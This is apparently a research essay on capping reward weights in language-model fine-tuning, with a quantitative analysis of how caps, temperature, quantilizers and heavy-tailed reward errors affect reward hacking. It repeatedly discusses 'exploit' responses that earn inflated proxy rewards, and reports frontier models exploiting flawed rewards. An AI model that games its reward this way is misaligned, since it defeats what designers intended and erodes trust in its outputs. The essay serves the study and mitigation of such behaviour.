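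Heavier tails require a higher cap, which Ionides describes as slightly strange. More of the average then comes from the tail, so cutting the tail adds more bias. Even with the best cap, the mean squared error (squared bias plus variance) falls only as n^(−2(1−k)). At k = 0.7, halving the typical error takes about ten times as many samples, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

When k is below 1/2, the error of the raw weights already falls at the ordinary rate. A cap can still reduce the error somewhat, but one that grows too slowly makes the rate worse. Since k is rarely known, Ionides recommends a cap proportional to √n. This cap grows faster than n^k for every k below 1/2, so it preserves the ordinary rate there. The estimate still converges for every k below 1, and its distribution is approximately Gaussian in large samples when h is bounded. When k is high, √n is lower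 than the best cap, so the error falls more slowly. At k = 0.7, the mean squared error falls as n^(−0.43) instead of n^(−0.6).

Ionides tested the rule on a Gaussian target with standard deviation 1 and samples from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.75, for which k is about 0.44. A cap of n^0.25 eventually did badly because of bias, and a cap of n^0.75 removed too little variance. The √n cap did almost as well as the best cap chosen with full knowledge of the distributions. In a second test, on a model of cholera epidemics, the √n cap again did about as well as the best cap, and n^0.25 was again too low.

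For weights with an unknown scale, such as reward weights, the cap becomes √n times the average weight. Quadrupling the number of samples then doubles the cap and raises the capped reward level by β · log 2, which is only 0.035 units of reward at β = 0.05.

The right choice of n for a training run is less clear. If n is the batch size, a batch of 64 gives a cap of 8 times the average weight, however long the run lasts. Counting all 64,000 samples from 1,000 such batches would raise the cap to 253 times the average. One argument for the larger cap is that random errors partly cancel over many updates, while the bias from truncation pushes in the same direction every time. But Ionides's theory concerns a single average under a fixed target, so it doesn't settle which n to use for a policy that changes as it trains.

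### How much weight a cap removes

Take again the power-law weights that exponential rewards produce, with P(w > x) = x^(−1/k) for x above 1. Their mean is 1/(1 − k), and a cap at C removes on average

∫ x^(−1/k) dx from C to infinity = C^(1 − 1/k) · k/(1 − k)

Dividing by the mean gives the share of the total weight that the cap removes, k · C^(1 − 1/k). At k = 0.7 and C = 20, the cap applies to about 1.4 per cent of samples and removes about 19 per cent of the weight.

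| k | Samples above a cap of 20 | Weight removed by a cap of 20 | Weight removed by the √n rule, n = 10,000 | Weight removed by the √n rule, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.03% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 19% | 5.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.9 | 3.6% | 65% | 42% | 32% |

The proportion of samples above the cap is easy to log during training, but it is a poor guide to the share of weight removed. Between k = 0.5 and k = 0.9, the proportion of samples above the cap rises by a factor of about 14, while the share of weight removed rises by a factor of 26, to nearly two thirds. When the tail is heavy, raising the cap reduces that share only slowly. At k = 0.7, the cap would have to be about 20,000 to remove only 1 per cent of the weight.

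### Where the extreme weights fall

Losing 19 per cent of the weight need not matter much if the lost weight comes from samples that contribute little to the average. Ionides expects this is usually the case. A reasonable sampling distribution should match the target wherever h contributes a lot, so the extreme weights should mostly fall where h is small.

Reward weighting reverses this because the weight exp(r/β) rises with the reward, so the samples with the highest rewards always get the largest weights. Ionides also considered capping the product h · w but advised against it, because it would cut the extreme values of h that contribute most to the average. When h is the reward, capping the weight has the same drawback, since the weight and the product are largest for the same samples.

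The size of the damage depends on what is being averaged. Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes only the size of a training step, so the relevant estimate divides by the total weight. If s is the share of weight that the cap removes, then in a very large sample

bias = −(s/(1 − s)) · (average of h over the removed weight − average of h under q)

For a property unrelated to reward, the two averages are equal and the bias is zero. For the reward itself, the bias is always negative, because the cap reduces the weights of higher-reward responses by a larger proportion. Properties typical of low-reward responses have a positive bias, so capped weights overestimate how common they are under the target.

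In the power-law example with k = 0.7, suppose the base policy's rewards are exponential with mean 1, so β is about 1.43. The average reward under the target is 3.33. Capping the weights at 20 lowers the weighted average to 2.06. The cap applies to 1.4 per cent of samples but removes more than half of the improvement over the base policy.

The theorems still apply in the example. Convergence requires a growing cap and finite averages of |h| and h² under q, and the reward meets this condition. The reward also grows only as the logarithm of the weight, a case that Ionides covers with almost the same rates. But we can't expect the bias to be small at any particular cap.

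In training, h is the gradient of log π(y), the direction in which the parameters move to make y more likely. We have no reason to expect this gradient to be small for rare responses. For example, if a model has one adjustable score per response, the gradient is close to zero for a response that already has nearly all the probability and much larger for a rare one.

### Pareto smoothing

Pareto smoothing keeps the largest weights in order instead of making them equal. Vehtari and colleagues reuse the curve fitted for k-hat and replace the z-th smallest of the M largest weights with

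F⁻¹((z − 1/2)/M), for z = 1, …, M

where F⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the fitted distribution. With 64 samples M is 12, so the largest weight becomes the value at the 96th percentile of the fitted tail. A final step prevents any smoothed weight from exceeding the largest raw one.

Vehtari and colleagues compared the methods over 1,000 repetitions on exponential distributions with k of about 0.66. Raw weights had the least bias and the most variation, and truncated weights had the most bias. Smoothing removed most of the variation with much less bias than truncation. It also had the smallest overall error in almost every further test with Gaussian and Student's t distributions. At k = 0.7, the squared error of smoothing fell roughly as n^(−0.6), the rate that Ionides derives for the best cap, even though smoothing estimates k from the sample and doesn't require knowing it in advance. The usual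 error estimate for truncated weights was too small once k exceeded 1/2, so a truncated average can look more precise than it is.

They also found that caps based on the average weight have a weakness, because one enormous weight raises the average and therefore the cap. If the exploit with reward 10 from the earlier example appears in a batch of 10,000 at β = 0.5, its weight of 485 million raises the average weight from about 6 to about 48,500. The √n rule then sets the cap at about 4.9 million. All the other weights are far below this cap, so the exploit still holds 99 per cent of the total weight. A fixed cap of 20 would reduce its share to about 0.1 per cent.

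Smoothing is less sensitive to a single extreme value, but it works best with continuous rewards. If several of the top responses have the same reward, smoothing can give them different weights based only on their position in the sorted list.

### Exponents in place of caps

Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning*, objected to caps in a different setting, where a system such as a recommender learns a new policy from logs of an old one. Their weights are policy ratios, π/π0. Their example has 100 actions, and the expected reward falls evenly from 0.1 for action 1 to 0.001 for action 100. The old policy chooses action 50 in 95 per cent of cases and spreads the rest equally over the other 99.

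A policy that always chooses action 1 has a weight of 1,980 on each logged use of that action. With n = 50,000 records, Aouali and colleagues set the cap at 100, which is of the order of √n. Action 1 then appears to earn about 0.005, while action 50, whose weight is close to 1, appears to earn its true 0.051. Maximising the capped estimate therefore leads back to the old policy, though action 1 is almost twice as good. Setting the cap at exactly √n, or 224, gives the same result. Action 1 comes out ahead only when the cap exceeds about 1,010, which the √n rule reaches at around a million records, so the guarantee of eventual convergence does not prevent this error with fewer records.

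Aouali and colleagues replace the cap with an exponent a between 0 and 1, using either π/π0^a or (π/π0)^a. For the first form, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that

|bias| ≤ E_π[1 − π0^(1−a)]  and  variance ≤ E_π[π / π0^(2a−1)] / n

At a = 1 the bias is zero, and lowering a reduces the bound on the variance. But the exponent still needs tuning. In the 100-action example, exponential smoothing also favours action 50 unless a is above about 0.91.

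A reward weight is a constant multiplier, so a sample at the cap still pushes the model towards that response, with strength C. The objection that a cap removes the gradient from samples above it therefore applies to the ratio π/π0, which changes as π learns, but not to reward weights.

Applying an exponent between zero and one to a reward weight only raises the temperature. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) give evidence in *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* that a moderate power can work better than either extreme. Their method learns the value of actions from fixed data. Its weights are occupancy ratios, which compare how often the current policy would reach a situation and take an action with how often this happens in the data. They raised the weights to different powers on 100 data sets from a simulated control task and compared the returns with those from unweighted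 training.

| Power | Change in return |
|---|---|
| 0 (unweighted) | 0 |
| 0.1 | +3.37 |
| 0.2 | +5.14 |
| 0.5 | +6.88 |
| 1 (raw weights) | −16.17 |

The raw weights did far worse than no weights. But the occupancy ratios were estimates, and errors in them may partly explain this result. In a simpler test with only a few states, raw weights and weights raised to the power 0.2 did equally well. A reward weight is calculated exactly from the recorded reward, so it has no such estimation error, but any error in the reward carries over to it.

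A cap and a power distribute the weight differently even when they reduce the noise by the same amount. In the power-law example, a cap of 20 and a power of about 0.62 each give an effective sample size of 43 per cent of a large batch.

| Weights | Effective sample size | Weighted average reward | Share of weight on rewards above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 100% | 1.00 | 0.005% |
| Capped at 20 | 43% | 2.06 | 0.03% |
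| Raised to the power 0.62 | 43% | 1.76 | 0.3% |
| Raw | falls to 0 | 3.33 | 5% |

The cap gives the higher average reward because it doesn't change any of the moderately large weights. The power puts ten times as much weight on the very highest rewards as the cap does. Which is better depends on whether those rewards are genuine.

### Logarithmic estimators

Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, change the way the samples are averaged. If z is a sample's reward multiplied by its policy ratio, their estimate is

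−(1/t) · log(average of exp(−t · z))

for some positive t. When t is close to zero this is the ordinary average. For larger t, a huge z makes exp(−t · z) vanish, so no single sample can dominate.

They first tried it on a Pareto distribution with mean 1 and k = 2/3. With 10 samples and t = 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.13, against 1.54 for the ordinary average. Because t was fixed, the bias stayed at about 0.16 from 10 samples to 10,000, as it would with a fixed cap. In their theory, t can shrink as the data grow. In terms of the tail index, 1/t should grow at close to n^k, the same rate as Ionides's best cap, and the error then falls nearly as fast as it does with that cap.

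A second experiment compared nine estimators on rewards with very heavy tails, using 1,000 samples and 10,000 repetitions. The log-sum-exponential estimator had a mean squared error of 0.67, over half of which was squared bias, compared with 4.2 for exponential smoothing and 134 for truncation. Truncation did badly because it limited the policy ratio but not the reward, which was the main source of the extreme values. Capping exp(r/β) would avoid this problem because the weight includes the reward.

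When used for training, this estimator reduces the influence of extreme samples more than a cap does. Differentiating the formula shows that a sample's influence on the policy is proportional to z · exp(−t · z), which peaks at z = 1/t and then falls. At t = 0.1, a sample with z = 100 has about 1/800 of the influence of one with z = 10. An extreme exploit would therefore have almost no influence, but neither would an equally extreme success.

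Logarithmic smoothing, one of the closest alternatives in that experiment with an error of 0.78, is gentler. It replaces each z with (1/c) · log(1 + c · z) for a positive constant c. Applied to a reward weight exp(r/β), the result would rise almost linearly with the reward once the weight is large. The best responses would keep their ranking, but the gaps between their weights would be far smaller than with the exponential.

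### Choosing the threshold from the data

Ionides also proposed choosing the cap by estimating the error at every possible value and taking the minimum:

estimated error = (estimated bias)² − variance of the bias estimate + variance of the truncated average

The bias estimate is the average amount by which the cap changes h · w in the sample. In Ionides's examples this method did about as well as √n. But if no weights in the sample are above a given cap, the bias estimate for that cap is zero, whatever the true tail looks like. Ionides concedes that the bias is hard to estimate in the situations where truncation matters most.

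In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) derive an explicit formula for the threshold in problems such as choosing treatments from medical records. The weight is one over the probability that a patient received a given treatment. When a weight exceeds the threshold, their method drops the weighted correction and relies on a model's prediction of the outcome. They bound the mean squared error by the sum of a bias term, which is the squared share of cases above the threshold, and a variance term, which grows with the weights below it. The threshold that minimises this bound is always either zero or an observed weight, so a computer can find it by sorting the weights and checking each candidate.

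They also show the harm high variance can do, using a toy problem with two policies. The estimate for the worse policy was so noisy that the learner chose it 36.5 per cent of the time. The 100-action example has the opposite problem, because its cap is so low that the learner never leaves the old policy.

Their method needs a second source of information about the cases it drops. Reward-weighted fine-tuning has none, and dropping every sample above a threshold would discard the responses with the highest rewards.

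### When removing the weights works better

A more accurate estimate doesn't always produce a better policy. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, found that with very many actions, the main obstacle is optimising the objective, more than getting an accurate estimate. Weighted log-likelihood objectives, which include reward-weighted fine-tuning, consistently beat more sophisticated estimators on data sets with up to a million actions.

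Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, report a striking case in which the best treatment of a heavy-tailed weight was to remove it. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts a problem, a much larger model writes a critique, and the small model tries again. Training then teaches the small model to produce the improved answer without seeing a critique. Because the second answer comes from a different prompt, an unbiased update must multiply each sample by

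probability of the answer given the original prompt / probability of the answer given the prompt with the critique

Over a long answer, this ratio can be extremely large or small. Song and colleagues compared the full correction, two clipped versions of it, and no correction. On logic puzzles and competition mathematics, training without the correction was more stable and ended with higher accuracy. Training with the clipped versions was still unstable. They conclude that variance mattered more than bias.

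The weight removed in this experiment was a policy ratio, so the result doesn't show that training can do without reward weights. Song and colleagues still multiplied each sample by its advantage, which is the reward of the second answer minus the average reward of first attempts. With rewards between 0 and 1, the advantage lies between −1 and 1 and has no heavy tail to cap. Setting a reward weight to 1 for every sample would remove the reward from training.

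The bias may also have helped here. The full correction gives little weight to answers the model would rarely produce without a critique, and these include the corrected solutions that training is meant to teach. Removing the ratio gives those answers full weight. A cap on exp(r/β) has the opposite effect on rare successes, because it reduces the weight of the highest-reward responses.

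## Why capping a weight amounts to capping the reward

Capped weights are biased estimates of the original target, but they are exact for a slightly different reward, which equals the original up to the capped reward level r_C and stays constant above it.

The proof is short. By definition r_C = β · log C, so C = exp(r_C/β). The exponential function always increases, so the smaller of two exponentials is the exponential of the smaller argument:

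min(exp(r/β), C) = min(exp(r/β), exp(r_C/β)) = exp(min(r, r_C)/β)

A programmer could remove the cap on the weights, cap the rewards at r_C instead, and get the same training updates. Everything that the KL derivation established for r therefore holds for min(r, r_C) too. With unlimited samples and a model that can represent any distribution, truncated training maximises

Σ π(y) · min(r(y), r_C) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

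and the policy at the maximum is

q_C(y) = π0(y) · min(w(y), C) / Z_C

where Z_C is the average capped weight under the base policy. If two responses both reach the ceiling, their weights are equal and cancel when one probability is divided by the other. Training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their frequencies under the base policy alone decide which is more common afterwards.

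The reward ceiling depends on what goes into the exponent. AWR (Peng and colleagues) uses the advantage, the reward minus a baseline, so its reward ceiling is the baseline plus β · log C. The baseline is lower in hard situations, so the same reward can be above the ceiling in a hard situation and below it in an easy one.

### Four kinds of answer

Suppose β = 1 and the base policy gives four kinds of answer to a prompt. Most are ordinary, some are good, one in a thousand is excellent, and one in a thousand is an exploit that scores higher than the excellent answers.

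| | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Weight at β = 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 403 | 2,981 |
| Share under the base policy | 90% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Target share, no cap | 18% | 14% | 8% | 60% |
| Target share, C = 500 | 36% | 29% | 16% | 20% |
| Target share, C = 20 | 54% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Target share, β raised until the largest weight is 20 | 79% | 18% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

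Without a cap, exploits come to dominate the model's answers. Capping the weight at 500 amounts to capping the reward at 6.2, just above the reward for excellent answers, so it reduces only the weight of exploits. The share of excellent answers doubles because probability shifts from exploits to the other three kinds of answer. Capping the weight at 20 amounts to capping the reward at 3.0, which gives excellent answers and exploits the same weight, and both stay rare.

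No cap can make exploits rarer than excellent answers here, because the base policy produces both equally often. If it produced exploits ten times as often as excellent answers, exploits would still be at least ten times as common under any cap.

### Limiting the largest weight with temperature

Raising the temperature also shrinks large weights. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method when dividing credit among the tokens of a single response. The token weights average 1, and for each response the paper uses the smallest temperature of at least 1 that keeps every token's weight within a set limit.

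The last row of the table applies the same rule to reward weights. To bring the largest weight down to 20, β must rise to 8/log 20, or about 2.67. The weight of an excellent answer then falls to about 9.5, so exploits are about twice as common as excellent work. The higher temperature also weakens the preference for good answers over ordinary ones, even though the reward has no fault at that level. Good answers get 18 per cent of the probability, compared with 44 per cent under the cap.

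Temperature preserves the ranking at the top, but in this example the cap would give a higher mean reward, 1.04 against 0.56, even if the answers with reward 8 were genuine.

Under the temperature rule, an extreme reward also affects how the model learns from other answers. If exploits earned 20 instead of 8, β would have to rise to about 6.7. The share of good answers would fall to 12.5 per cent and that of excellent ones to 0.23 per cent. With weights capped at a fixed 20, the shares would not change.

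### A limit on growth

Dividing the capped target by the base policy gives

q_C(y)/π0(y) = min(w(y), C)/Z_C ≤ C/Z_C

So no response can become more than C/Z_C times as likely as it was before fine-tuning. The same limit applies to any behaviour, since its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its responses. In the example, the limit is 12 for a cap of 20 and 198 for a cap of 500. Without a cap, exploits become 595 times as common. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because it depends on the average of log(π/π0), and a rare response can become much more likely without changing that average much.

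The limit on growth is C/Z_C, where Z_C is the average capped weight. If no reward is negative, every weight is at least 1, so Z_C is at least 1 and the limit is at most C. With negative rewards, the limit can exceed C. In the example, subtracting 2 from every reward while keeping C = 20 raises the limit from 12 to 77. A training team can estimate the limit by dividing C by the average capped weight in a large sample.

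Even without a cap, bounded rewards limit how much one round of exponential weighting can change a probability, but the limit is often very weak. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that if rewards lie between −R and R, no probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2R/β) in one round. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that factor is about 2 × 10^17.

The growth limit also covers harms that nobody has listed. Let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying the inequality above by π0(y) · c(y) and summing over responses gives

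average cost under q_C ≤ (C/Z_C) · average cost under π0

If each exploit does 100 units of harm and other answers do none, the average harm per answer is 0.1 under the base policy. It rises to 1.2 under the target with a cap of 20, to 20 with a cap of 500, and to 60 without a cap.

A growth limit alone is worth little. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a similar guarantee without optimising the reward at all. But among all policies with the same growth limit, the capped target scores highest on the original KL-penalised objective. To see why, suppose a designer keeps the original reward and KL penalty but requires that no response become more than K times as likely. The best policy multiplies each base probability by w/λ where that is below K and by K everywhere else, with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to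 one. This is the capped target, with λ = Z_C and C = K · Z_C.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had already proposed making AI agents safer by limiting how much more likely any action can become, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summarised the paper in *New paper* (2015). An ordinary optimiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f. The trusted distribution might be the actions a person would be likely to take. With f = 0.1, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. With f = 0.01, the factor is 100.

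A quantilizer also achieves the highest utility possible when no action may become more than 1/f times as likely. It does this by raising the best actions to that limit, in order, until the probability runs out.

A quantilizer with f = 8.3 per cent can be compared fairly with a cap of 20, because both have a growth limit of 12. Both policies produce 1.2 per cent exploits and 1.2 per cent excellent answers. The quantilizer's other answers are all good, while 54 per cent of the capped target's answers are ordinary. The quantilizer's average proxy reward is therefore 2.12, compared with 1.04 for the capped target, but its KL divergence from the base policy is 2.30, compared with 0.43.

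The difference comes from the KL penalty, which a quantilizer lacks. As β approaches zero with r_C fixed, the capped target gives vanishing probability to responses with rewards below r_C, and the rest keep the same relative probabilities as under the base policy. The limit is a quantilizer whose f is the probability that a response from the base policy reaches r_C. Filtered fine-tuning with r_C as the reward threshold has the same target.

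How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. Filtered fine-tuning is an obvious candidate, but its guarantee depends on how well the network fits the target. Commenters on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* suggest avoiding training by drawing many responses from a trusted language model and choosing at random among the best. Taking the single best of N samples also makes any response at most N times as likely, because a response can be chosen only if it is one of the N draws.

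### Objections to the guarantee

The guarantee is relative to the base policy, so it is only as good as that policy. MIRI lists this dependence among the main weaknesses of quantilizers, and it is a concern for language models. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), frontier models exploited flawed rewards in several simple text-based environments without any training on those tasks. If the base policy in the example produced exploits 5 per cent of the time, in place of ordinary answers, the target with a cap of 20 would produce them 39 per cent of the time. The growth factor is only 7.7, but the model would be useless.

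The number of ways to reach an exploit also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in a few states. Its quantilizing agent picks at random among the states with high observed rewards. If the agent can reach any state and stay there, high rewards are common, and at most 0.1 per cent of states have wrong rewards, it loses at most about 0.06 in reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1.

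They then give an example in which one action leads to an honest state and all the others lead to a state with a falsely high reward. A soft-max policy, which chooses actions in proportion to their exponentiated values, spends nearly all its time in the false state at any temperature. The quantilizing agent picks between the two states, so it ends up in the false one only half the time. Capped weights would have the same problem as the soft-max policy if the base policy chose actions evenly. Nearly all of its probability would lead to the false state from the start, and a cap does not group actions that lead to the same state.

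Another objection concerns benefits that the proxy reward omits. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the designers' true reward into the proxy and a hidden remainder. If the remainder is never positive, the expected loss from it under a quantilizer is at most 1/f times the expected loss under the trusted distribution, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. The cost bound for capped weights has the same form, with C/Z_C in place of 1/f.

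The guarantee fails when the remainder can be very good as well as very bad. Suppose half of the base policy's responses have a hidden value of +100 and the other half −100. The average is zero, so the base policy looks harmless. If the proxy ranks the bad half higher, a quantilizer with f = 0.5 selects only responses worth −100. Carey proves that if hidden values have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution has any guarantee. If they have a lower limit but no upper one, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee, and a quantilizer's is weaker.

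Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, for example, the proxy was the car's displacement to the right, and the trained optimiser stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. Quantilizers had higher true scores than the optimisers in all three games. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, a game with a one-legged robot, where it copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and in Video Pinball, which was the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The experiments therefore support limiting optimisation more than they support the theorem, because the method worked best in Hopper, where the theory gave no guarantee.

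Growth can also multiply when a harm depends on several decisions. Suppose two answers each have a growth limit of 12, and a harm occurs only if both are exploits. The chance of that harm is one in a million under the base policy and about one in 6,900 under the capped target, 144 times higher. If the harms of separate answers add up instead, the factor remains 12. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to decision problems with many steps, assuming independent costs, and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. The same multiplication can occur within a single AWR episode, because AWR weights and caps each action separately. Language-model methods that give a whole response one weight avoid it within that response.

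### Repeated rounds

Training in rounds multiplies growth too, because the weights of successive rounds compound. If every round draws fresh samples from the latest policy and uses the same rewards and cap, then after T rounds

π_T(y) ∝ π0(y) · min(w(y), C)^T = π0(y) · exp(T · min(r(y), r_C)/β)

After T rounds, the reward ceiling is still r_C, but the effective temperature has fallen to β/T and the largest weight relative to the original policy has grown to C^T. With a cap of C = 20, that weight is 400 after two rounds and 8,000 after three.

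| Rounds with C = 20 | Ordinary | Good | Excellent | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 44% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 13% | 76% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 70% | 14% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 25% | 37% | 37% |

The odds of an exploit against an ordinary answer are 0.02 after one round, 0.44 after two and 8.9 after three. By round five, exploits are also more common than good answers.

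The fixed ceiling still matters in the long run because responses above it keep their base proportions however many rounds follow. Exploits in the example can therefore never exceed 50 per cent. More generally, no response can become more than 1/P times as likely, where P is the base policy's probability of a reward at or above r_C. Here P is 0.002, so the limit is 500. Lowering the ceiling to 2, the reward of a good answer, raises P to 0.1 and reduces the limit to 10. Endless training would then produce 98 per cent good answers, 1 per cent excellent ones and 1 per cent exploits. The lower ceiling makes long training much safer but removes any preference for excellent answers over good ones.

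This protection disappears if the ceiling rises. Suppose that training keeps the cap on the exponentiated advantage at 20 throughout, but resets the baseline to the latest policy's average reward before each round. After two rounds the average reward is about 3.4, so the ceiling is at 6.4, above the reward for excellent work. Exploits therefore get more weight than excellent answers in round three, and reach 58 per cent. The ceiling then rises to about 10, which is higher than any reward, and exploits reach 91 per cent in round four. The process should be slower in AWR, because its baseline and training data also draw on older policies.

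Methods that learn from the best of several samples compound in a similar way. *BOND* (2024) trains a language model to imitate the best of n responses from an anchor policy. With a fixed anchor, rewards soon levelled off, especially for smaller n. When the anchor was updated to the latest policy every 1,000 steps, rewards kept rising even with n = 2 or 4, and the model kept moving away from the original. In the ideal case, T rounds of best-of-n equal taking the best of n^T samples from the original policy, so five rounds with n = 4 amount to best-of-1,024. This method has no reward ceiling, so the highest-scoring responses become more likely in every round.

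Keeping the original policy as the anchor in every round prevents the compounding but limits improvement. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of this kind of training makes a model only as good as best-of-N sampling from the original policy.

### From the target to a trained network

The growth limit applies to the ideal target, but a trained network can exceed it. Carey gives two reasons that also apply here: training uses a finite sample instead of the base distribution, and the network only approximates the policy the theorem covers.

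A finite sample can have a large effect. In the four-answer example, about one in ten batches of 100 answers contains an exploit. Suppose such a batch has 90 ordinary answers, 9 good ones and 1 exploit. With a cap of 20, the exploit has 11 per cent of the total weight. A model that fits this batch perfectly produces exploits 11 per cent of the time, which is 113 times the base policy's rate, although the theoretical limit is 12 times that rate. Larger batches and fewer passes over the same data bring the result closer to the target.

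The identity treats each response separately, but neural networks generalise between similar responses, since an update that makes one response more likely changes parameters that affect many others. Training on one program that prints the expected test answers may teach a model to look for test answers elsewhere, including in ways that no sample contained. Generalisation can also help, since a few excellent answers may teach a method that improves many ordinary ones. The size of either effect depends on which features the network learns, and the formula for q_C doesn't include this.

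Developers can measure how far the trained model departs from the target, because they can compute the probability a language model assigns to any response. They can sample new responses from the trained model, compute π(y)/π0(y) for each one, and compare these ratios with the limit C/Z_C. Ratios far above the limit would show that training has amplified some responses more than the capped weights alone can explain.

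## When the highest rewards are errors in the reward

The argument that capping the reward weights reduces reward hacking depends on three assumptions about the reward and the training set-up, any of which can be false. The first is that exploits tend to earn extreme rewards, above the capped reward level r_C. The second is that most of the good behaviour worth learning earns less than r_C, so the cap doesn't change its weights. The third is that r_C stays fixed during training, so the model cannot outgrow it.

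The bias formula for capped weights gives a more exact condition. Let h be a response's true value, meaning how well it does what the designers want. The cap then raises the average true value under the target exactly when the responses that lose weight have a lower average true value than the uncapped target, with each response counted in proportion to the weight it loses. The case for a cap therefore depends on the true value of the responses with the highest proxy rewards.

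### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of the true value and an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the catastrophic version, the proxy reward rises without limit while the true value ends up no higher than under the base policy.

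Their main theorem concerns rewards whose upper tail falls more slowly than any exponential. For such rewards, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence from the base policy as small as anyone likes. The proof constructs the policy:

1. Choose a constant c and a very high reward t.
2. Raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, and scale down all the others to compensate.
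3. Each of the favoured responses earns more than t, so the average reward rises by at least about c.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · (−log P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than t, so this cost shrinks to zero as t increases.

For c = 10, a power-law tail and an exponential one give very different costs:

| Base policy's tail, P(r > t) | Gain in average reward | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
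|---|---|---|---|
| t^(−3) | about 15 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| exp(−t) | about 10 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

At t = 1,000,000, the policy differs from the old one in only 1 response in 100,000, and the KL penalty barely discourages the new policy. If the extreme rewards are errors, the average true value hardly changes.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow. Weighted likelihood training may also fail to find these policies because it can only reinforce responses that appear in its samples. In the power-law example, the base policy earns a reward above 1,000 once in a billion samples.

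When errors are light-tailed, lowering β instead raises the true value of the optimal policy without limit, provided that the true value is also light-tailed, has no upper limit and is independent of the error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic failure. Capping the weights sets such a bound because it amounts to capping the reward.

### Stricter filters can select worse responses

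Kwa and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for a policy that samples from the base policy and keeps only responses with a proxy reward of at least t. Filtered fine-tuning would ideally produce this policy, and capped weights approach it as β falls to zero with r_C = t. If errors are independent and light-tailed (slightly lighter than exponential), raising t increases the average true value without limit, again provided that true values have no maximum. If errors are heavy-tailed, the average true value eventually returns to the base policy's as t rises.

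A heavy-tailed error distribution is almost flat far from its centre. A reward of 100 requires an error of 99 if the true value is 1 and an error of 101 if it is −1. When those errors are about equally likely, a reward of 100 gives almost no information about the true value.

Suppose half of the base policy's responses are good, with true value 1, and half are bad, with true value −1. The table compares standard Gaussian errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail.

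| Minimum proxy reward | Good responses, Gaussian errors | Good responses, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 96% | 88% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 87% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 83% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% |

If the errors are Gaussian, a designer should set r_C as high as the number of available samples allows. If they are heavy-tailed, r_C should be close to 1, and increasing it to 10 loses most of the benefit of the reward.

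Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, found the same division for best-of-N selection, assuming that true values are bounded and errors are independent. As N grows, the average true value of the selected response approaches the best possible if the errors are Gaussian. It levels off above the overall average if the errors have exponential tails, and returns to that average if the tails are heavier.

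Their simulations also show that a heavy tail can be hard to detect. When the errors followed Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, performance had always started to fall by N = 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at that point, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### Light-tailed errors can also cause hacking

The reassuring results for light tails depend on the error being independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice, because open reward models appeared to have light tails, yet Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that optimising a reward model too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that produce large errors also make responses worse.

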